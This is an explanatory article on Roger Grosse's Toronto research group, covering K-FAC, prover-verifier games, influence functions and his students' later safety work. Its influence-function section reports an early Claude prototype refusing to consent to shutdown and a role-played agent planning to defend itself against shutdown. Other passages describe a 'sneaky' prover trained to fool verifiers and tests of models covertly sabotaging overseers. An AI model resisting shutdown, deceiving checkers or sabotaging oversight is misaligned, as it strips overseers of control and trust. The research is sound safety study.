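# Roger Grosse's students and his influence on academic AI safety research in Canada

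## Grosse's Toronto group before it turned to safety, 2013 to 2020

Roger Grosse is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also works on the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, including when they are capable and act on their own. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Grosse's students matter to AI safety because they learned methods in Toronto for analysing how neural networks train, then applied them to the safety of large language models. One of them, Cem Anil, now works on alignment at Anthropic.

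For years before it turned to alignment, Grosse's group tried to understand how neural networks train. On his university page, Grosse writes that the aim was to use that understanding to make networks train faster, generalise better, estimate their own uncertainty and need less tuning by hand. He calls alignment "the most important thing we can be working on now".

### From Stanford to the Vector Institute

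Grosse studied symbolic systems and then computer science at Stanford, where he published with Andrew Ng on methods for learning features from sound and images. According to the Vector Institute's profile *Roger Grosse*, he took his doctorate at MIT under Bill Freeman and Josh Tenenbaum and came to Toronto as a postdoc before joining the faculty. His 2014 thesis, *Model selection in compositional spaces*, concerned how a program can search through many possible statistical models built from simple parts. By 2013 he was already publishing with Ruslan Salakhutdinov, then a Toronto professor, so his Toronto work began slightly before he finished his doctorate.

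In March 2017 a coalition of governments, companies and Toronto researchers opened the Vector Institute, an independent non-profit for AI research. Grosse was one of its founding members. A photograph in Toronto Global's *The Vector Effect* shows him in the front row of the founders with Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey, Raquel Urtasun and David Duvenaud. The Vector Institute's launch release, *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017), names only one founding scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, the deep learning pioneer who became its chief scientific advisor. Neither source describes a particular role for Grosse in founding the institute.

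The Vector Institute's stated purpose was economic. Ontario committed $50 million and more than 30 companies committed over $80 million across ten years. In return, Vector was to graduate more deep learning specialists than any other institution in the world and help Canadian firms use them. The release does not mention safety, but the institute now lists AI safety as a research area alongside machine learning and deep learning.

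The Vector Institute explains that it neither admits students nor grants degrees, so a graduate student in Grosse's group enrols at the University of Toronto, receives a Toronto degree, and belongs to Vector through the supervisor. Most Vector faculty also hold a university post. IT World Canada's *Toronto’s Vector Institute expands its AI mission as it finishes assembling team* quotes a different offer for researchers who would rather not teach, under which Vector becomes their legal employer and the university gives them a cross-appointment to supervise students. Because the same paper is very often both a Vector paper and a University of Toronto paper, adding up the two institutions' papers risks counting the credit twice.

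In November 2017 Vector added ten faculty members, effectively doubling its size, according to Synced's *Vector Adds Brains* (2017). One of the ten was Jimmy Ba, who had already written papers with Grosse.

Grosse's other source of support was a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the chairs for the federal government. He was appointed in 2017 and renewed in 2023, according to CIFAR's profile *Roger Grosse*. A chair is mostly a research budget. Each holder belongs to one of three institutes (Vector, Mila in Montreal or Amii in Edmonton) and gets five years of dedicated funding (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). One round provided $24 million for 42 chairs, an average of about $570,000 each (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI talent*).

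Chair funding pays mainly for people. Csaba Szepesvari, a chair holder in Alberta, told interviewers for CIFAR's *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem* (2025) that the money let him enlarge his group, support more postdocs and free students from some of their work as teaching assistants. Nicolas Papernot, Grosse's colleague in Toronto, told CIFAR (2025) that the programme had funded his Vector membership. The money is for AI research in general, from drug discovery to autonomous vehicles, so a chair holder can change subject without changing funder, as Grosse later did.

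### Why curvature helps, and why it is expensive

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers attached to its connections, until the loss is small. The loss is a score for how wrong the network's predictions are. Gradient descent does this by computing the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and taking a small step downhill:

new weights = old weights − α × gradient

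Here α is the learning rate, the size of the step. Computing the slope over all the data is too slow, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

The same step size, α, has to work in every direction. Curvature is how fast the slope changes as the weights change, and the Hessian matrix contains it, with one entry for every pair of weights. Near the bottom of a valley, each step multiplies the remaining distance along a direction of curvature h by (1 − αh). If αh is above 2, the distance grows. The most sharply curved direction therefore limits how large α can be, which makes progress along the flat directions very slow.

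In the lecture notes *Taylor Approximations*, Grosse measures a curvature of about 1.36 in one direction of a toy network and 0.0004 in another. If those were the only two directions, and α were chosen so that the first reached the bottom in a single step, the distance left in the second would take around 2,200 steps to halve. Grosse adds that slow progress in flat directions is not always bad, since some of them do not matter and others lead to overfitting.

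Newton's method is the classical way to correct for uneven curvature. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. If the loss is a quadratic bowl, the method reaches the minimum in one step.

Nobody can do this directly for a neural network. Even a small layer, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, has 1 million weights. The Hessian has a row and a column for each weight, so for this layer alone it has one trillion entries. Just storing them at four bytes each would take 4 terabytes, before inverting the matrix. The graphics card on which Grosse and his co-author ran their 2015 experiments had 3 gigabytes of memory.

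### K-FAC

That co-author was James Martens, also at Toronto, who in 2010 had published a way around the problem called Hessian-free optimisation. It never constructs the matrix, but it may need hundreds of extra passes through the network for each update. A faster alternative was to keep only the diagonal of the matrix and ignore how weights interact, but this gave up most of the benefit. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) estimated that Hessian-free optimisation takes roughly a hundred updates where a diagonal method takes ten thousand to a hundred thousand. They wanted updates as good as Hessian-free ones, with each requiring close to the computation of a diagonal update. Their method, K-FAC, has four steps.

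It begins by replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative curvature, and dividing the gradient by a negative number sends the step uphill. The Fisher matrix averages products of gradients, using targets drawn from the network's own predictions, and never has negative curvature. For the usual loss functions, it matches a standard approximation to the Hessian.

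Next, the simpler version of K-FAC treats the layers as independent and drops every entry that links weights in different layers. (A more accurate version keeps some links between neighbouring layers.) In the slides *Second-Order Optimization*, Grosse (2022) counts the entries for three layers of the size above. The full matrix has 9 trillion entries and the three separate blocks have 3 trillion, which is still far too many to be practical.

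The third step saves the most storage. On any one training example, the gradient for the weight that joins input j to output i is the input's activity, a, times the error signal that comes back to the output, g. Each entry of the block pairs two weights, so it is the average of a product of two activities and two error signals. K-FAC replaces this with the average of the two activities' product times the average of the two error signals' product. All the activity averages fit in one 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, A, and all the error averages fit in another, G. The whole block is then the Kronecker product A ⊗ G, which replaces each entry of A with a copy of G scaled by that entry. This large matrix never has to be written out. A and G together hold 2 million numbers per layer, so three layers need 6 million, where the separate blocks needed 3 trillion.

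The last step is to invert A ⊗ G. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the inverses of A and G, which means the two matrices can be inverted separately. Inverting an n by n matrix takes about n³ operations, so this reduces the total for one layer from 10¹⁸ operations to about two billion.

The third step is the weak point because it treats an average of products as the product of the averages, which is correct only under special conditions. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation that probably never becomes exact under realistic assumptions, but they defended it with experiments. In a small digit-recognition network, the approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the true matrix. They also compared K-FAC with a well-tuned version of stochastic gradient descent on three standard, difficult problems in which a network compresses and reconstructs images. They reported that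 K-FAC could be much faster, although each update requires several times more computation. K-FAC also needed extensive corrections to prevent absurdly large steps, and without one of them the raw update was close to useless.

Grosse shares the credit for K-FAC. Martens presents it as one of his own two methods in his thesis, *Second-Order Optimization for Neural Networks*. In the K-FAC paper, Martens and Grosse acknowledge that Tom Heskes had proposed a similar factorisation in 2000, but argue that the new parts, above all the automatic control of step size, made the method work in practice.

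K-FAC did not replace ordinary training. Grosse's slides sum up the results as "sometimes amazing, sometimes meh". A likely reason, found in the syllabus of his University of Toronto course *Topics in Machine Learning* (2021), is that random noise in the gradient limits progress when batches are small, and knowing the curvature does not remove that noise. Curvature becomes the bottleneck only when batches are large. K-FAC did last as a way of approximating curvature, and the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) still ranks it among the most prominent in deep learning.

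### The students and what they worked on

Grosse's *Publications* page lists 37 conference papers from 2013 to 2020, none with the word "safety" or "alignment" in the title. Eight have natural gradients, second-order optimisation or Kronecker factors in the title, including extensions of K-FAC to image networks, to training across many machines and to reinforcement learning. The others cover a wide range of topics, including how to measure the quality of generative models, how to train a network without storing its intermediate results, why weight decay helps, and how to turn a recording of one instrument into the sound of another.

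Guodong Zhang is on eight of the 37 papers, James Lucas on six, and Paul Vicol, Shengyang Sun and Chaoqi Wang on four each. Yuhuai Wu is on three, including the K-FAC work on reinforcement learning and a study of how automatic tuning goes wrong when it accounts for only the next few steps. Co-authorship doesn't show exactly who belonged to the group, which had no clear boundary. Vicol and Lucas wrote some of these papers with other Toronto professors as well.

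Anil was still an undergraduate in engineering science when he co-wrote *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018), which studies networks whose output never changes by more than their input does. Such networks resist adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image imperceptibly to change the network's answer, because a small change to the image can have only a small effect on the output.

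Limiting the weights in every layer is the obvious way to enforce the bound, but it restricts what the network can express too severely. The absolute value function, for example, respects the bound. The standard activation function, ReLU, passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network normally builds |x| by adding ReLU(x) to ReLU(−x), but the two output weights of 1 sum to 2, which exceeds a limit of 1. Halving them to meet the limit gives only half of |x|. The paper's replacement, GroupSort, puts the units in small groups and sorts the values in each group. If the inputs are x and −x, the larger one is |x|. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it doesn't shrink them. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that GroupSort networks, under one way of limiting the weights, can approximate any function that respects the bound. They left open whether the same holds under the limit that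 is often easier to train with. A second paper in 2019 extended the approach to image networks.

This is the early work closest to safety, but the connection is loose. Robustness to altered images was a mainstream machine learning topic, and the same bound was also useful in statistics and for keeping training stable.

Juhan Bae's first paper with Grosse was about tuning hyperparameters, the settings a person fixes before training, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. The usual way to choose them is to train many times with different settings and compare the results. Another way is to treat the choice as a bilevel problem, in which an inner optimisation finds the best weights for given settings and an outer one adjusts the settings to do well on held-out data. Solving the outer problem requires knowing how the best weights would change with the settings. Matthew MacKay, Vicol,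 Grosse and colleagues trained networks to predict this in 2019. *Delta-STN* (Bae and Grosse, 2020) improved the method by modelling the change in the weights directly, as a linear response to a small change in the settings, and by using a linear approximation of the resulting change in the network's predictions.

In its safety research, the group would ask Bae's question about training data instead of settings: how would the trained model differ if a given example had counted for slightly more? An influence function estimates the answer using the inverse of the Hessian, which K-FAC had made practical to approximate. Grosse was teaching this connection by early 2021. His course notes use influence functions to introduce the standard approximation to the Hessian and leave faster training for a later week. He names Anil and Zhang as the course's teaching assistants. *Studying Large Language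 Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues, 2023) then used EK-FAC, a more accurate refinement of K-FAC, to trace language models' behaviour back to the text that produced it.

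## The first safety projects with Anil and Bae, 2021 to 2023

Grosse explained why he turned to safety in a short statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He wrote that people had built dangerous technologies before, but none that deliberately pursued long-term goals that conflicted with human goals. He thought machines smarter than people were likely within a few decades, and that a good outcome depended on preparing well in advance. The statement is undated, but he probably wrote it around 2021, since he was still an assistant professor and described the work on checkable answers as under way.

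He intended to focus on safety as much as he could "while maintaining the quality of the research", and listed four directions for his group. One was to train networks to give answers that are easy to check. Another was to understand when training produces mesa-optimisers, networks that carry out their own search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the training goal. The other two were to develop better tools for understanding networks and to better understand scaling laws, the regular ways in which performance improves with size, data and computing power.

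Grosse turned his interest in checkable answers into a paper with Anil in 2021, and his search for better tools led to his work with Bae on influence functions. Neither mesa-optimisers nor scaling laws appear in any title on his University of Toronto publication list.

### Prover-verifier games

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang, Yuhuai Wu and Grosse used neural networks for both roles in a game from complexity theory, played between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker, trusted verifier. The game reflects the fact that people can often check a solution they could not easily have found. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, for example, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check the answer. Grosse's CIFAR chair supported his part of the work.

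The networks receive a problem with a yes-or-no answer. The prover sends a message, and the verifier answers based on the problem and the message. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even when that is wrong. Their rewards therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no. The aim is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can always get it to answer yes when that is correct, and sound, meaning that no prover can get it to answer yes when that is wrong.

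Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, so the verifier has to guess. The verifier could use any clue to the right answer to reject false cases, which would lower the prover's reward. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

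If the verifier commits first, it can choose, for instance, to answer yes only when the message contains two whole numbers above 1 whose product is the number in question. The prover then does best by sending real factors when they exist, and no message gets a yes for a prime number. A verifier with a worse rule would gain by switching to this one, because the prover would respond with real factors. So at an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy in this way, the verifier must be both sound and complete.

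The verifier also has to choose its rule before it sees the problem. Otherwise it can ignore the prover and always give the answer that happens to be right. The game has eight versions, depending on the order of moves and when the problem appears, and the guarantee holds in the two where the verifier commits first. If both players choose at the same time, before the problem appears, a sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is an outcome where the verifier ignores all messages.

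The experiments used this simultaneous version because calculating how one network would respond to every change in the other takes a lot of computation. In the first task, the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and earns reward when the verifier outputs 1. The prover chooses which token to send, but cannot send "1" when the input is 0 or "0" when the input is 1. A "0" or "1" therefore proves what the input is, while the other tokens prove nothing, so a sound verifier outputs 1 only when it receives a "1". In the second task, FindThePlus, a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares contains a plus sign, and the answer depends on its colour. The verifier can look at only part of the grid, and the prover sends it coordinates for where to look.

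High accuracy during training would have been weak evidence, since the verifier might just have learned some quirk of one prover's messages. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true case in both tasks. It also rejected every false one, except that its score fell to 0.99 when they optimised the messages in FindThePlus. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero at rejecting false cases. (The tables label this score precision and the captions call it specificity. Only specificity can be zero for a verifier that accepts every true case.)

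Both were toy problems with an obvious way to check the answer. Anil and colleagues left harder problems to future work, including ones whose answers nobody yet knows how to check.

### OpenAI's version for language models

OpenAI took up the idea three years later because language models' written reasoning could become hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

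The remedy was a prover-verifier game played in rounds. Each round first trains a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct, then trains the large prover in two roles, which its prompt assigns. The "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it rates highly. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick stops working. The verifier moves first, as in the 2021 theory, but the sneaky role is new, since Anil's prover always argued that the answer was yes.

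By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they could judge the untrained model's. The prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

The verifier also became harder to fool. The method worked when the verifier was trained with roughly a thousandth of the prover's computation, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

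OpenAI tested the method on only one dataset. Training also requires the correct answers, which is a serious limitation for a technique meant to help people oversee systems on problems they cannot solve themselves. The finding that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker than the rest because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues credit the 2021 Toronto paper with first connecting prover-verifier games to alignment. One of them, Yuri Burda, had written several papers with Grosse in 2015 and 2016, which may have helped the idea reach OpenAI, though the citation is the only firm evidence. Others have since built on OpenAI's version. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model only to be correct and a second, a "translator", to rewrite its solutions so that they are easy to check.

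### Deriving the influence function

Bae worked with Grosse on tracing a model's output to the training examples responsible for it. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the two versions, but repeating this for every example takes far too much computation. In the 1970s, statisticians developed influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

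Write J(θ) for the average loss over N training examples, where θ stands for all the model's weights. At the best weights, θ*, the gradient of J is zero. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. If L is the loss on that example, the new best weights θ(ε) satisfy

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ means the gradient. Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term becomes the Hessian, H, times the rate at which the best weights move. The second becomes ∇L(z, θ*). Rearranging gives the influence function:

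dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Adding a second copy of the example corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N. Multiplying the result by the gradient of a measurable quantity, such as the probability of a particular answer, gives an estimate of the effect on that quantity.

Suppose, for example, that the model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 3. The curvature is 1, and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence is 3. Dropping the 6 means ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts that θ will change by −0.75. But the true change is −1, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

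The prediction falls short because the formula keeps the curvature fixed, while dropping one of four examples removes a quarter of it. Dividing −0.75 by the remaining 0.75 gives exactly −1. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 1,000 examples the formula would be 0.1% short.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Influence functions are less reliable for neural networks than for a mean, which has one best value. A network has many good settings of its weights, and practitioners usually stop training before it reaches any of them. In 2020 Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with actual retraining and concluded that the estimates were often "fragile" and "erroneous". Bae, Ng and colleagues, with Grosse as senior author, investigated the cause in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022).

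They separated the mismatch into five parts:

- **Warm start.** Retraining normally starts from scratch and may end at a different solution. The formula describes small moves away from the finished network.
- **Proximity.** To make the matrix invertible, practitioners add a small constant to the curvature, called damping, which keeps the weights close to their old values.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, training further changes the network even when nobody removes an example.
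- **Linearisation.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- **Solver error.** For a large network, the inverse of the Hessian is itself only an approximation.

Bae and colleagues measured the parts by training each network and then retraining it 20 times, leaving out a different example each time. Warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network they tried. All five parts were small in logistic regression, which has a single best solution.

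Linearisation and solver error are mistakes in the calculation. The other three arise because the formula is answering a different question from the one people had assumed, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It starts from the finished network and asks which weights minimise

(change in predictions on the training data) − ε × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (distance moved)²

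where λ is the damping. In other words, how would the network change if it had to do worse on one example while otherwise keeping its predictions and weights about the same? The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and three versions of the truth, for networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished network | PBRF |
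|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The agreement with the PBRF is less surprising than it looks, because Bae and colleagues built the formula's assumptions into the PBRF. The agreement is also weaker when measured by rank correlation, which is only 0.52 for LeNet. Still, the PBRF gave researchers a well-defined target for testing faster approximations. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't require predicting the exact result of retraining. It is harder to say whether the PBRF is good enough to explain why a language model behaves as it does, and the next project did not settle that question.

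### Searching a language model's training data

By 2023 Grosse was a visiting researcher at Anthropic, where Bae and Anil also worked. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) said that the project relied heavily on Bae's doctoral work and that Anthropic's Nelson Elhage built the core infrastructure. The method thus came largely from Toronto, and Anthropic supplied the models and engineering. Grosse, Bae and Anil, all from Toronto, shared first authorship of the paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. It studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had reached about 300 million.

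Inverting the Hessian was the first obstacle, and the group's earlier work on optimisation helped overcome it. K-FAC's two matrices for each layer determine a set of directions and the curvature along each one. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million directions, but K-FAC computes all their curvatures by multiplying pairs drawn from 2,000 numbers. EK-FAC, which George and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each of the million separately. To apply the inverse, one expresses the gradient in those directions, divides each component by its curvature plus the damping, and converts the result back to the original coordinates. Finding the directions and curvatures takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once per model.

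The other obstacle was the training data. The formula needs a gradient for every passage it considers, and covering the whole corpus would cost as much as training the model, for every question asked. The team tried two ways around this:

- **Filtering** kept the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question, using a standard search technique called TF-IDF. This was cheap, but it hid the most interesting cases, in which a passage and a response share an idea and few words.
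- **Query batching** computed each passage's gradient once and compared it with dozens of questions together. Gradients are as large as the model, so the team stored the questions' gradients in a compressed form, with negligible error. This let them search at least 10 million unfiltered passages.

Checking the estimates by retraining would have taken too much computation, so the team compared EK-FAC's estimates with the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the standard iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. Both were more accurate than estimates that ignored curvature. Grosse said in the talk that the team had first considered EK-FAC a naive baseline. The team did not run this check on the larger models, which produced the most interesting results.

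### What the search found

The most consistent finding was that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. When a user asked an early prototype of Claude to consent to being shut down, it refused and said it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the training passages that most increased the likelihood of this reply only shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing". For the largest, the top passage was a scene from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer Hal seems lonely, and the second was about a man near death in a desert.

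The same English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the exchange in the smallest model, but a strong influence in the largest. A legal text about elevator clips influenced the smallest model's response to a maths problem about selling hair clips, while worked mathematics influenced the largest model's response.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* concludes that the model does not appear to recite individual training examples. A small share of passages accounted for much of the influence on a response, but no single passage came close to explaining the whole response. As a control, the team entered famous quotations, and the search returned passages containing the exact text, so it can at least detect obvious memorisation.

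The finding about role-play is the most relevant to worries about misaligned AI. The team asked the assistant to plan paperclip production like a superintelligent agent, and it proposed acquiring resources and defending its factory against shutdown. The training passages that most influenced the largest model's response were about the dangers of superintelligent AI, and many discussed the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Grosse noted that asking about staplers did not produce a similar response. The team concluded that such behaviour comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's motives, but Grosse pointed out that whatever a model writes affects what it does next, so an imitated wish to avoid shutdown could still lead to action.

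The assistant that gave these replies was also larger than the models in the search and, unlike them, had been through fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes its behaviour. The search can show where a model learned a response, but not why the finished assistant gave it. Grosse said he ultimately wanted to understand fine-tuning, since he expected any serious failure, such as a model scheming against people, to come from that stage.

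The finding about word order has the best support. The team invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the office came before the name. When the name came first, the influence fell to what the name alone would produce, as if the model had learned nothing about how the two were related.

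Owain Evans and colleagues later tested this by training models, and called the effect the reversal curse. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order, it did no better than chance when tested in the other. This confirmation matters because influence functions often fail to predict the results of retraining.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, both of which Bae had identified in smaller networks. Their most fundamental objection was that a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour. Grosse's group has since revised the method. A 2024 paper led by Bae approximates an example's effect through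 the course of training, and a 2025 paper addresses how to compute the inverse Hessian step more accurately.

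## Where the students went and what the group studied next, 2024 to 2026

Anil finished his doctorate under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton and became a research scientist at Anthropic, on the same Alignment Science team as Grosse. His work there includes studying how attackers can get around a model's safety training. He was also one of four lead authors on a 2024 set of tests for sabotage, in which a model covertly undermines the people overseeing it. The tests suggested that minimal precautions were enough for the Claude models of that time, but that developers would probably need stronger ones soon.

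Public sources don't confirm whether Bae has finished his doctorate or where he works now. Grosse described him in 2023 as a student "working at Anthropic", but a July 2025 paper lists him at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. He has also taken attribution methods to other groups. dblp's *Juhan Bae*, an online bibliography of his papers, lists three from 2024 and 2025 that Grosse did not co-author. They cover tracing the outputs of diffusion models (the kind behind many image generators), identifying which documents help language models reason, and using influence functions to make language models less toxic.

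Two newer students were still in Toronto in late 2025. Stephen Zhao writes that he left a finance job in 2018 to study computer science so that he could do alignment research. He took a master's degree under Grosse and Jakob Foerster in 2022, working on how AI agents can learn to cooperate, and stayed for a doctorate. Grosse gave him a place to do alignment research, but Zhao had that goal before he joined the group. Andrew Wang, a doctoral student of Sheila McIlraith and Grosse, had already worked with other Toronto researchers on finding risky behaviour by AI agents in a simulated environment.

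Johannes Treutlein studied at Toronto and wrote three papers with Grosse but was not his student. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Johannes Treutlein* lists Stuart Russell as his doctoral adviser at Berkeley. In MATS's profile *Johannes Treutlein*, he credits that training programme with getting him deeper into safety research and matching him with a mentor, Evan Hubinger. He has worked at Anthropic since 2024. That year he, Anil, Grosse and colleagues trained a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models, but it suggests that removing dangerous facts from training data may not stop a model from inferring them from what remains.

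Yuhuai Wu and Guodong Zhang were on the founding team of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023, though they may have left since. Both had co-written the 2021 paper on checkable answers, so working on one safety project did not commit a student to the field. Chaoqi Wang worked with Grosse and Sanja Fidler during his master's degree in Toronto, then joined Uber's self-driving car group and pursued a doctorate at the University of Chicago.

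| Name | Documented tie to Grosse | Safety-relevant work | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cem Anil | Doctorate, co-supervised with Hinton | Checkable answers, influence functions, sabotage tests | Anthropic (2024 or later) |
| Juhan Bae | Doctoral student | Training data attribution | University of Toronto and Vector (July 2025) |
| Stephen Zhao | Master's, then doctoral student | Finding and reducing bad outputs | University of Toronto and Vector (October 2025) |
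| Andrew Wang | Doctoral student, co-supervised with McIlraith | Training data attribution, risks of AI agents | University of Toronto and Vector (late 2025 or later) |
| Chaoqi Wang | Master's student, with Fidler | None in his papers with Grosse | University of Chicago, doctoral student (undated) |
| Guodong Zhang | Frequent co-author, teaching assistant | Checkable answers | xAI (2023) |
| Yuhuai Wu | Frequent co-author | Checkable answers | xAI (2023) |
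| Johannes Treutlein | Co-author only | Inferring hidden facts from training data | Anthropic (since 2024) |

Grosse is known to have supervised five of the people in the table, and four of them did safety-relevant research with him. Wu and Zhang were probably his students too. Including them would make it four of seven, or six of seven if the paper on checkable answers counts as safety-relevant.

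None of these fractions is a good estimate for the whole group. The table leaves out frequent co-authors such as James Lucas, Paul Vicol and Shengyang Sun, and a search for safety work is more likely to find the people who do it. Bae and Andrew Wang count as working on safety mainly because training data attribution is treated as safety research, though the same methods are also useful for pricing data and settling copyright disputes. Anil is the only one of the five with a confirmed job in safety outside the university.

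### Following one example through training

Bae's main project after the 2023 study was to fix a basic mismatch between influence functions and the way people train models. The formula assumes that training has reached the best weights, but developers usually stop sooner. It also doesn't account for the order of training, which matters for language models because fine-tuning comes after training on a huge body of text. To use the formula, researchers have to pool the data from both stages and treat the final weights as the best ones for both, even if fine-tuning erased part of what the model learned earlier.

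Unrolling treats training as a sequence of steps, each depending on the weights from the one before, and follows the effect of one example through them, so it doesn't need a notion of best weights. If the example counts slightly less in the loss, the update in which it appears changes. Every later step then multiplies this change by (1 − αh) in a direction of curvature h, where α is the learning rate. The same factor determines how quickly ordinary training approaches a minimum of the loss.

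Suppose the example's gradient, g, and the curvature stay constant for K steps. Adding up the effects from all the steps gives, apart from a constant factor,

response = g × (1 − (1 − αh)ᴷ) / h

In a direction of curvature h, the influence function gives g/h. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, unrolling gives almost exactly the same result when the curvature is 1. But when the curvature is 0.001, the influence function gives 1,000g and unrolling gives about 10g, because 100 steps are too few for the weights to get close to the minimum in such a flat direction.

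Exact unrolling has to keep the weights from every training step in memory, and the largest network it was known to have been used on had 300,000 parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an approximation called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs only a handful of saved copies of the network. The formula above then gives the response within a segment.

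SOURCE carries a change through a later segment by multiplying it by e^(−αKh), the fraction that remains. If a second stage of training also has a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, a change from the first stage almost disappears where the curvature is 1, but keeps 90% of its size where the curvature is 0.01. EK-FAC makes these calculations practical by providing a list of directions and the curvature along each.

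The derivation also gave an interpretation of the damping constant, λ. The response over one segment behaves much like g/(h + λ), with λ = 1/(αK). Ordinary influence functions are therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment. People had been tuning the damping by hand, but the derivation implies that it should depend on the learning rate and the length of training.

In the main test, Bae and colleagues picked 100 random halves of the training data and retrained the network on each half several times. They measured the rank correlation between each attribution method's predictions and the retrained networks' behaviour. SOURCE beat the other methods on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling when each method could use only one training run. When the methods averaged over ten runs, SOURCE came first on every task except one image classification task.

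SOURCE's advantage was clearest in the situations it was designed for. Bae and colleagues trained some networks for only three passes over partly corrupted data. Here influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that ignores curvature, while SOURCE still did best. The researchers trained other networks in two stages, first on images from several sources, such as digits rotated by different angles, and then on images from one further source. They used each method to identify which first-stage images mattered to the final network. In both settings, SOURCE with one training run usually did better than the other methods with ten.

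All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, which is what the influence formula was originally for. The effect of one example is small and hard to distinguish from the randomness of training. SOURCE also takes more computation than influence functions, about six times as much when it uses six saved copies of the model, or three times as much in a simplified version with three segments.

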